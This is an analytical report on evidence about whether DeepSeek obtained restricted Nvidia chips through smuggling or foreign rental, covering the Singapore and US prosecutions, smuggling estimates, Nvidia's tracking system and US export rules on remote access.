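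According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 Aperia's managers told Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they were buying. Li allegedly told Super Micro in November 2023 that he was an employee of Luxuriate Your Life, and that the company would keep its servers and lease them to others. US rules require American suppliers to check who will use the most advanced chips, so a false answer from a buyer in Singapore could make a sale to a forbidden customer look lawful.

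The servers went from Singapore to Malaysia. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, said on 3 March 2025 that investigators did not know whether the servers had stayed there. The investigators suspected that the declared destination was false and thought the servers might contain Nvidia chips, though Shanmugam said of the chips that this was "the highest I can put it at". Singapore asked the United States and Malaysia for records because it could not follow the goods beyond its own border.

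The case has grown a good deal since then.

| Date | Charged | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Wei, Woon, Li | Lying to suppliers about the servers |
| April 2026 | Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer | Conspiring with Wei and Woon in 2024 to mislead Dell |
| July 2026 | Three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life | False representation |
| November 2026 | Shi Bingzhe, Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquiring 917 servers that were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud |

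In July prosecutors also brought money-laundering charges against Aperia's managers. The police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. Wei's lawyer called the charges mistaken, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026). The case was still ongoing in mid-November, and Shi and his two companies were due back in court on 4 January 2027.

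The November charges give the best indication of the scale of the case. Superphi and NJ Global Financial bought the 917 servers from Aperia in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, and the equipment was worth more than US$100 million, according to Fakti.bg's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which drew on Channel NewsAsia. If the total was only slightly above $100 million, the average server cost about $109,000. A server with eight H100s would have cost roughly $276,000 to $386,000 at the prices Epoch AI collected, so most of the 917 probably held fewer chips or cheaper ones.

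Servers bought for $100 million would have contained about 2,100 to 2,900 H100s. That would be a serious breach if they went to China, and more than enough chips to train a model like V3. But even if every server had gone to DeepSeek, the total would be well short of the 10,000 H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to the company. Aperia may have sold other servers that are not part of these charges.

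Singapore's choice of charge also limits what a conviction would prove. Singapore enforces export controls agreed by groups of countries, but it has no legal duty to enforce those that the United States imposes alone, so its prosecutors charged the defendants with deceiving their suppliers. The prosecutors could win by showing that Aperia never meant to use the servers itself, without tracing any chips to China or proving that anyone broke American law.

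### Was DeepSeek the customer?

The link to DeepSeek comes from the press and American politicians. The Straits Times, as cited by Infobae, wrote that the case came to light after the US inquiry into DeepSeek. The House committee described the three men's alleged exports as exports to DeepSeek. The published descriptions of the charges do not name DeepSeek as a buyer or the intended user.

Shanmugam told reporters that the case was "unrelated" to the speculation about evading US controls on Nvidia chips, according to the Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with his statement a few minutes later that the servers might be subject to those controls. He seems to have meant that Singapore had acted on its own, after an anonymous tip-off that did not come from any government.

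A Bloomberg reporter then asked Shanmugam whether any of the chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek in particular. Shanmugam said that the servers had gone to Malaysia and that there was some basis for assuming they had moved on, but that he did not want to speculate.

The dates leave open the possibility of a link to DeepSeek. Aperia's alleged deception began in November 2023, just after the United States blocked exports of H800s to China. A Chinese laboratory that wanted more fast chips would then have had to find another way to get them. But this was true of any Chinese AI company, and DeepSeek was a small buyer compared with Alibaba or ByteDance.

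### The Megaspeed inquiry

Singapore's investigation of February 2025 also covered Megaspeed, which rents out computing power. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023. Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days of its creation, and it later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

The Commerce and Justice departments described their own inquiry in a joint statement on the night of 16 November 2026. Commerce began it in 2024, before the alarm over DeepSeek's R1, after its monitoring found signs of possible chip diversion. Investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June. That month, American agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal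 investigation, according to MeriTalk, a site that covers US government technology.

Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gives the date of the visit as 24 June 2025 in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It describes the visit as a post-shipment check, in which US officials ask to see whether exported goods are where the exporter said they would be, and says Megaspeed agreed to it voluntarily. The ministry also complained that this was the first it had heard of American interest in the company. By then, the two governments had been investigating Megaspeed separately for four months. The ministry does not report what the agents found.

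The Singapore police questioned Alice Huang the same day and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that they had too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the suspected false declarations. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed, so they gave her a stern warning and barred her from returning to Singapore. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

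A lack of foreign records has hampered the police, who were trying to establish whether servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia had gone on elsewhere and wanted information from Super Micro. The ministry says Super Micro gave limited cooperation, and that the US Justice Department and the FBI provided little help despite several requests from the ministry starting in September 2025. Super Micro says it cooperates fully with law enforcement and that Megaspeed was never its customer or an end user of its products. Both accounts could be true if Megaspeed's servers came from other makers, or if the police wanted Super Micro's records for the Aperia side of the investigation.

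Accounts also differ on why the American case moved from the Commerce Department to the Justice Department. The New York Times reported that Commerce halted its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the agents running it, according to TNW's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia stepped in, NYT reports*. TNW had not verified the report. The joint statement presents the move as an ordinary next step after the site check. House Democrats have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

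Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. The affair raises the question of whether Nvidia was slow to act against a customer it had reason to distrust. US officials reportedly suspected Alice Huang of working for Chinese intelligence, but the attorney general said investigators had reached no conclusion, according to CNN reporting cited by MeriTalk. China calls the accusation groundless, and Singapore did not investigate her for espionage. Even if the accusation were true, it would not show where Megaspeed's chips went.

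On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Companies on the list need a licence to receive US exports and will probably not get one. The department also listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, and six companies that an official linked to Megaspeed. According to the Reuters report *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Apex lent money in 2024 to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, which pledged its whole business as security. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will contest the listing.

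A listing requires much less proof than a conviction. Commerce cited a significant risk that Megaspeed was involved in diversion, and did not have to show that a particular server had reached China.

### The data centre in Shanghai

The most concrete evidence of restricted chips in China comes from loan documents. Chinese companies that borrow against their servers have to register the equipment, and reporters have found several of these records for the Yangtze River Delta Project, a large data centre in Shanghai. The table combines findings from Bloomberg with those from a Reuters report carried by The Korea Times, *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026).

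| Company | Equipment | Value or loan |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 cabinet with 72 Blackwell chips | 96 million yuan loan |
| Shanghai Kezhan | A GB200 server | 90 million yuan loan |
| Shanghai Kezhan | 32 servers with H200s | Not reported |
| Shanghai Longjie | Servers with Hopper chips | 200 million yuan loan |
| Century Litong | Up to 512 servers, most of them listed at the site | Declared value of 1.42 billion yuan |

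Bloomberg identified the GB300 cabinet by its serial number, which matched that model in the warranty database of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it. A serial number is much better evidence than an anonymous tip, but a document can list equipment that is not where the borrower says it is. If the cabinet is in Shanghai without a US licence, somebody broke the export rules.

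Century Litong's servers are harder to judge because, as Reuters notes, the records do not establish that the chips were banned or show when they entered China. One entry lists 1,024 chips with a combined speed of 989 petaFLOPS (a petaFLOPS is 1,000 teraFLOPS). That is about 966 teraFLOPS per chip, close to the 989 of an H100, H800 or H200 and far above the 148 of an H20. The figure would be exactly 989 if whoever filled in the form converted teraFLOPS to petaFLOPS by dividing by 1,024 instead of 1,000. The chips were therefore probably fast Hoppers, but they could have been H800s that arrived lawfully before October 2023.

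Bloomberg also found some evidence of the journey from Malaysia to China, which Singapore's police had been unable to trace. In May 2025 Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", but the product code was for computing servers, and the price of $264,108 each is about right for a server with Hopper chips. At that price the shipment held about 42 servers, or some 330 chips if each had eight. The description seems meant to disguise the goods, though the document does not name the chips.

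The site has several links to Megaspeed. In 2024, the company used a picture of the project to describe its largest data centre to investors, without naming the country it was in. Shanghai Shuoyao says it provides services to Megaspeed as part of "ordinary commercial cooperation". The Chinese business outlet Caixin reported that Alice Huang controls the Tokyo company that owns most of Shanghai Kezhan. But Bloomberg has no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted equipment to the site.

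DeepSeek does not appear in the published records as an owner, borrower or tenant in Shanghai. The big Chinese companies linked to Megaspeed and the site are Alibaba, through its loan, and Tencent, an early partner in the data centre. DeepSeek reportedly builds its own clusters, and the US official who accused it of using Blackwells thought the chips were in Inner Mongolia.

The V4-Pro fingerprint does not tie DeepSeek to the site either, since it would match GB200 and GB300 systems anywhere. A cabinet of 72 chips is only about 3% of what DeepSeek would probably have needed to train that model. But the loan records cover only equipment that companies used as security, so the site may hold many more chips.

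### Denials, subpoenas and charges

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. It also says Alice Huang left in August 2025, two months after the site check. Reporters have been unable to reach her.

Jensen Huang told lawmakers at a session on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. His statement does not settle what Nvidia ought to have known. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had asked in November whether Nvidia knew its client, and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke of "wilful blindness" after the session. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the month after investigators asked for its records, which suggests it took the suspicion seriously once the government had raised it.

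Prosecutors have sent Nvidia subpoenas about Megaspeed and about Super Micro servers, which are the subject of a separate American prosecution. They regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling*. The joint statement announced no charges against Megaspeed or Alice Huang, as Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes. No charges had been reported by early December, and the inquiry could still end without any.

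## Other smuggling routes and the scale of the trade

Smugglers have taken banned Nvidia chips to China in large numbers. A Texas businessman has pleaded guilty to smuggling them, and US prosecutors have charged three men over servers worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved several hundred thousand H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A few thousand smuggled chips at DeepSeek would be a small part of that trade. But an estimate of the whole trade doesn't show who bought the chips, and prosecutors have not publicly tied DeepSeek to either of the two main American cases.

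### The American prosecutions

The official US count is 17 defendants in six investigations. The facts are firmest in Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas case, because two defendants, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*). Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified the shipping papers and received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. The department announced the case on the day President Trump said Nvidia could sell H200s to China (The Wire China, 2026).

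The $160 million includes failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists 1,776 chips from Hao Global as having reached China, based on the plea deal. At $25,000 to $35,000 a chip, $160 million would have bought about 4,600 to 6,400 chips, so perhaps a third reached China.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. They allege that Gong's associates used straw buyers, who claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN", and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After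 federal agents detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed a cover story to get it released.

According to the Department of Justice, Gong and Yuan each conspired with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and an unnamed "China-based AI technology company". DeepSeek fits that description, but so do many other companies. Hsu's shipments also began in October 2024, only a month before Dylan Patel published his count of Hopper chips, which is too late to explain most of the H100s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek.

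The Super Micro case is about 16 times larger but unproven. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker, with conspiring to divert $2.5 billion of servers to China. They also charged Ruei-Tsang Chang, who worked in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor. Chang was still at large when CNN's Scannell reported the charges, and the indictment does not name Super Micro. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

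The alleged scheme depended on a Southeast Asian company that prosecutors call "Company-1". According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, Liaw and Chang told the company's executives what to order from Super Micro, so the sales looked like ordinary exports to the region. Prosecutors argue that Company-1 could not have stored or used so many servers, and that brokers working with the defendants sent most of them on to China. They say $510 million worth arrived there in April and May 2025.

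Epoch AI estimates that $2.5 billion would have bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At the same average price, the $510 million would have bought about 16,000 chips, at least four times as many as DeepSeek probably needed to train both versions of V4.

The dates and the type of chip also fit the allegation against DeepSeek. B200s were leaving through this channel from April 2025, eight months before The Information reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled servers of that kind, and V4-Flash's fingerprint matches a B200 or B300. The case makes the supply side of The Information's story much more believable, but it does not connect the chips to DeepSeek. Bloomberg describes the buyers only as Chinese customers, and a chain of brokers stood between them and the men on trial.

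### Malaysia and Thailand

The United States put pressure on Malaysia soon after the alarm over R1. In March 2025 Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship" (Fortune, 2025). He and the digital minister set up a task force to tighten the rules.

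Customs records suggest that a lot of equipment moved on from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. A smuggler has good reason to hide a shipment from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide it from Chinese customs, because selling these chips is legal in China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of eight-chip servers at $264,108 each, the price on the Shanghai customs document that Bloomberg found, it would represent about 97,000 chips. This is an upper estimate, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons and many servers contain no AI chips.

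Shipments that openly name a banned chip are much rarer. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 such shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, enough to buy 400 or 500 H100s. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in six months, as part of larger contracts with little-known suppliers. It counted only chips named in the records, so it would have missed any shipped as "generic computer parts".

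Some Chinese companies take their data to chips abroad instead of bringing the chips into China. The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models in data centres there and take the models home. Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking the report, according to Fortune (2025). This kind of access doesn't show up in customs records, because no chip enters China. In June 2025 the State Department official accused DeepSeek of seeking similar access.

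The nearest parallel to DeepSeek's case is the White House's allegation about Moonshot AI. Kratsios's main accusation, on 22 July 2026, was that the company had copied Anthropic's Fable model. He also said it had acquired servers with GB300s and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3*. Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot had not responded publicly by the next day.

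Kratsios made two claims about chips, with different legal consequences. The servers he said Moonshot had acquired could be smuggled goods, but he did not say where they were, how many there were or who had sold them. The chips in Thailand may only have been rented. The State Department official's claims about DeepSeek's H100s had the same ambiguity.

The claim about Moonshot is still the stronger of the two, because Kratsios made it under his own name and specified a chip, and the fingerprint that DePue later found in Kimi K3 is consistent with it. Some experts doubted Kratsios's main accusation because Fable and K3 were released so close together, but their doubts don't affect the hardware claim. If he was right about the GB300s, a Chinese laboratory comparable to DeepSeek gained access to Blackwells both by acquiring servers and by using chips abroad. DeepSeek could have used either method.

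### Estimates of the total

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. Gregory Allen, a researcher at CSIS, wrote in testimony to a House committee that there was no public evidence of it before then, but that industry sources had described large H100 operations by early 2024. He cited The Information's interviews that year with members of eight smuggling networks, each of which had evidence of more than $100 million in H100 deals.

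Together those deals come to at least $800 million. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, according to Epoch AI, so the money would have bought roughly 11,000 to 21,000 H100s. DeepSeek could therefore have bought the 10,000 that SemiAnalysis attributed to it by the end of 2024 from these networks, but its purchases would have equalled half or more of the minimum sales of all eight.

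The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024 (*New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Its researchers, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, drew on press reports and a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. They found 132 listings for controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS (2025) called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Several dealers could also have advertised the same chips.

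Epoch AI published a larger estimate in April 2026 and compared it with those of CNAS and ChinaTalk. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals, which the authors thought had a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
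| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch rounds its total to 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It converts chips by their 8-bit speed, which gives nearly the same ratios as the 16-bit speeds used elsewhere in this report. Epoch did not publish the smuggling total of about two million that some press accounts attribute to it. That number may come from its remark that 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's computing power, which would put China's total at about two million.

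Epoch estimated the trade from both the export and import sides. For the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Super Micro case accounts for half of that and Megaspeed for another 39%, so nearly 90% of the documented total comes from two cases that no court has decided.

Epoch then discounted the allegations and allowed for smuggling that nobody had noticed. A simplified version of the calculation shows how much depends on the second adjustment. Epoch assumed that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. Taking the midpoint of each range reduces the 282,000 to about 191,000, and Epoch's allowance for inaccurate reporting, about 20%, reduces it to 153,000. Investigators and reporters, in Epoch's central assumption, had detected a quarter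 of the trade:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch ran many simulations with varying inputs and got a median of about 530,000. The same calculation would give about 190,000 if outsiders had detected 80% of the trade, and 1.5 million if they had detected 10%. Epoch's detection rate is an educated guess based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud.

At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips. It then added about a fifth for chips that buyers imported without a dealer. The median for the two years was about 700,000 chips, fairly close to the export-side figure. The agreement gives both estimates a little support, but both use press reports about some of the same dealers, and their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

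### How far the total bears on DeepSeek

The quantities alleged at DeepSeek are small compared with these estimates. SemiAnalysis's 10,000 H100s would be about 7% of the Hopper chips that Epoch believes reached China in 2024. Epoch thinks that some 140,000 B200s and B300s were smuggled in 2025, about half of that year's total. The 3,000 to 4,000 Blackwells that DePue's best estimates imply for V4 would be 2–3% of those. DeepSeek would not have needed a special operation to get them, since the Financial Times reported that the B200 was the most widely available chip on China's black market in mid-2025.

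These figures show that smuggling on this scale is plausible, but not that DeepSeek took part, because many others were buying. One broker in Epoch AI's list arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was for 2,400 chips, about as many as DeepSeek would have needed for V4-Pro. DePue found no sign of Blackwell in the newest readable models from Alibaba, Tencent and several others, so the fact that smuggled Blackwells were on sale doesn't show that a particular Chinese AI company trained on them.

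DeepSeek's absence from the prosecutions is also weak evidence that it didn't use smuggled chips. In the cases Epoch studied, middlemen handled the chips, so the final buyer would seldom appear on an American invoice. And a company in China could buy from a local dealer without breaking Chinese law.

The estimates don't cover the possibility that DeepSeek rented its Blackwells in Malaysia or Thailand. Epoch's figure of 660,000 counts only hardware that physically entered China, so the size of the black market can't be used to judge how likely such a rental is.

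### Nvidia's change of position

For most of this period, Nvidia denied there was a problem. In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. In Senate testimony on 3 December 2026, he accepted that smuggling was happening and placed it "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He told one senator that he had first suspected diversion "around 2025", according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*, so he may already have had doubts when he spoke in Taipei.

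Nvidia had begun to tighten its controls before the hearing. Earlier in 2026 it dropped half of the Asian companies it had approved in advance to buy its chips, and asked buyers not to rent more than half of their computing capacity to Chinese companies, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026). By early November, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join its tracking system, Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. The system is meant to let Nvidia verify the identity and location of its products during Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*.

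The chips' owner installs the software for the location check. The software measures how long messages take to travel between a chip and Nvidia's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* explained when the tool was still in development. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them takes at least 38 milliseconds. A fast reply to a server in Singapore can therefore prove that a chip is still in Malaysia, but a slow reply is only weak evidence that it has left, because busy networks also cause delays.

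Regular checks of this kind would make it much harder to empty a data centre after an inspection, as smugglers did in The Information's account. According to Allen, other smugglers prepared for inspections by copying the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China onto other machines. That would not defeat these checks, because the servers themselves have to answer messages from Nvidia, and one that had left for China would stop responding or respond too slowly.

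The checks are much less likely to expose chips that DeepSeek already has. An owner of smuggled servers in China would have no reason to install the software, and the new requirement doesn't cover DeepSeek because it isn't a cloud company. Fleet Intelligence would also be of limited use for H100s, since it can cryptographically verify the integrity of only Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, according to a summary on daily.dev of Nvidia's announcement.

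Fleet Intelligence's coverage is also limited. It monitored just over 100,000 chips at the end of November, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Even if all of them were Blackwells, they would provide about 1% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, based on Epoch's figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that, earlier in November, Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

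An audit could still help indirectly. If a Malaysian cloud company had bought 2,000 B200s and could not show them to auditors, investigators would know where to start, but they would have to trace the brokers' payments to identify the buyer. If the chips were all in place and DeepSeek had rented them, the location check would find nothing wrong, and only the cloud company's customer records would show who had used them.

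## Bought early, rented abroad or smuggled: what the law covers

DeepSeek could lawfully have used Nvidia chips that it bought before the United States restricted them or rented in data centres abroad. Shipping a chip to China without a licence after it was restricted broke US law. Early purchase explains the H800s used to train V3 but can't explain any H100s or Blackwells in China, so the legality of those chips depends mainly on where they were. By early December 2026, the US government had announced no charge or fine against DeepSeek and had not put it on the Entity List, although an interagency committee had approved a listing in 2025.

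### Buying chips

US export law covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country, including changes of user or purpose. A licence requirement therefore applies however many resellers and countries the goods pass through.

The 2022 licence requirement applied to chips shipped to China, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips* explains. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended it to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. For about a year between the two rules, a Chinese company could apparently have bought H100s for a data centre in Malaysia without a licence. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek or High-Flyer did so.

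### Renting abroad before November 2026

BIS long treated rented computing power as outside the export rules. In an advisory opinion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) reasoned that a cloud provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", so the provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. The main exception barred Americans from knowingly helping certain missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes, even by providing a service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2014) cited the same opinion when a company asked about cloud-based software.

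In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a warning about training AI models for Chinese companies. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covered suppliers who sent chips to a data centre knowing that it would do such training, data centres that switched existing chips to this work, and Americans who supported it. But a supplier needed a licence only if it also knew that the model would be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so training an ordinary chatbot for a Chinese company did not meet the test.

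DeepSeek's alleged military links make the test relevant. In his January 2026 letter, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP cited reports that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation planners were using DeepSeek's models, and that the armed forces were testing them for intelligence work. A data-centre operator that read those reports had reason to ask questions. But the military can download the models like anyone else, so its use of them doesn't show that DeepSeek trained them for military intelligence.

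### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a much broader rule on 15 November 2026 and filed it the next day. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS will judge applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

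The threshold is a total of 12 million TPP, BIS's measure of computing speed, across all the chips such customers can use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five GB200 cabinets would exceed it. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a company can't stay below the threshold by spreading a training run over several linked sites.

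The table compares DeepSeek's disclosed and alleged hardware with the threshold. The rule does not apply to past training, so the comparison only shows how much a laboratory could rent now without triggering it.

| Hardware | Total TPP | Multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| R1: 512 H800s | 8.1 million | 0.7 |
| V3: 2,048 H800s | 32 million | 2.7 |
| V4-Flash: 1,000–1,500 B200s (DePue's estimate) | 36–54 million | 3–4.5 |
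| V4-Pro: 2,000–2,500 GB200s (DePue's estimate) | 72–90 million | 6–7.5 |
| Alleged fleet of 10,000 H100s | 158 million | 13 |

A laboratory with 333 B200s, just below the limit, could pretrain a model like V3 in about five months if the chips ran at 35% of their maximum speed. Pretraining V4-Pro would take about 14 months. The rule therefore makes it hard to train the largest models on rented chips, but training smaller ones is still feasible.

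A data centre already above the threshold has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to keep such customers. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which would not help DeepSeek. The text also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported, according to National Law Review.

The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates has a separate requirement. These provisions target diversion, since a smuggler planning to take chips out of a Malaysian data centre would first need a licence to send them there.

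### Was renting already illegal?

BIS now says that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals. That rule required a licence for chips "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS reads this to include chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely uses more than half of the computing power. BIS has urged companies that broke the requirement to report themselves, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

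The claim can just barely be reconciled with the 2009 opinion. The opinion concerned the service a data centre provides, whereas the 2023 rule concerns the earlier shipment of chips to it. A supplier could therefore have needed a licence to ship the chips even if renting them out was not an export.

However, the 2023 text did not mention rented computing, and National Law Review mocks BIS for discovering the prohibition three years later. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past rentals "contestable". BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. WilmerHale points out that this support suggests BIS thought it needed a new law, and Congress has not passed one. A company prosecuted for a rental in 2025 could argue that the government had given it no fair warning.

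### Who can be liable

The duty to obtain a licence falls first on the exporter, but also on resellers that send chips on to another country. Anyone else, including a freight company, must not go ahead with a transaction they know involves a violation. Under the November rule, the owner or operator of a data centre can also be liable for giving Chinese customers too much access later, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

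The Bureau of Industry and Security quotes a definition of "knowledge" that includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as certainty. In its 2025 policy statement, the bureau warns suppliers not to "self-blind", or avoid finding out. Under the new rule, a data centre's refusal to answer questions about its customers counts against the chip supplier. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the supplier must resolve such a warning sign before shipping anything. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

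DeepSeek could be liable if it knowingly ordered smuggled chips or used a shell company to deceive a supplier. If it openly rented chips, the supplier or the data centre was mainly responsible for the licence. If it bought chips from a Chinese dealer, its liability would depend on what prosecutors could show it knew about their history.

Prosecutors seldom reach the foreign buyer. The invoices usually name a middleman, the witnesses and records are abroad, and China has no extradition treaty with the United States. Prosecutors can charge someone they can't arrest, as they did with one of the three men in the Super Micro case, but they still need evidence that would stand up in court.

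The Entity List avoids most of these difficulties because BIS's 2025 policy statement allows the agency to list a foreign company even if no violation has occurred. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in November 2026 solely for a risk of diversion.

### The law applied to DeepSeek's chips

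DeepSeek probably bought the H800s used for V3 before the October 2023 restrictions. Nvidia confirmed that the 512 H800s used for R1 were bought before then, and those may well have come from the V3 cluster. DeepSeek is unlikely to have rented the chips abroad, because Nvidia made the H800 for China and a foreign data centre would normally have bought the H100, which has faster links between chips. The other 1,536 chips could have been shipped later without a licence, since their delivery dates are not public. Purchase and delivery records would show how those chips arrived, but would not settle the separate claim that the cluster broke the limits on supercomputers.

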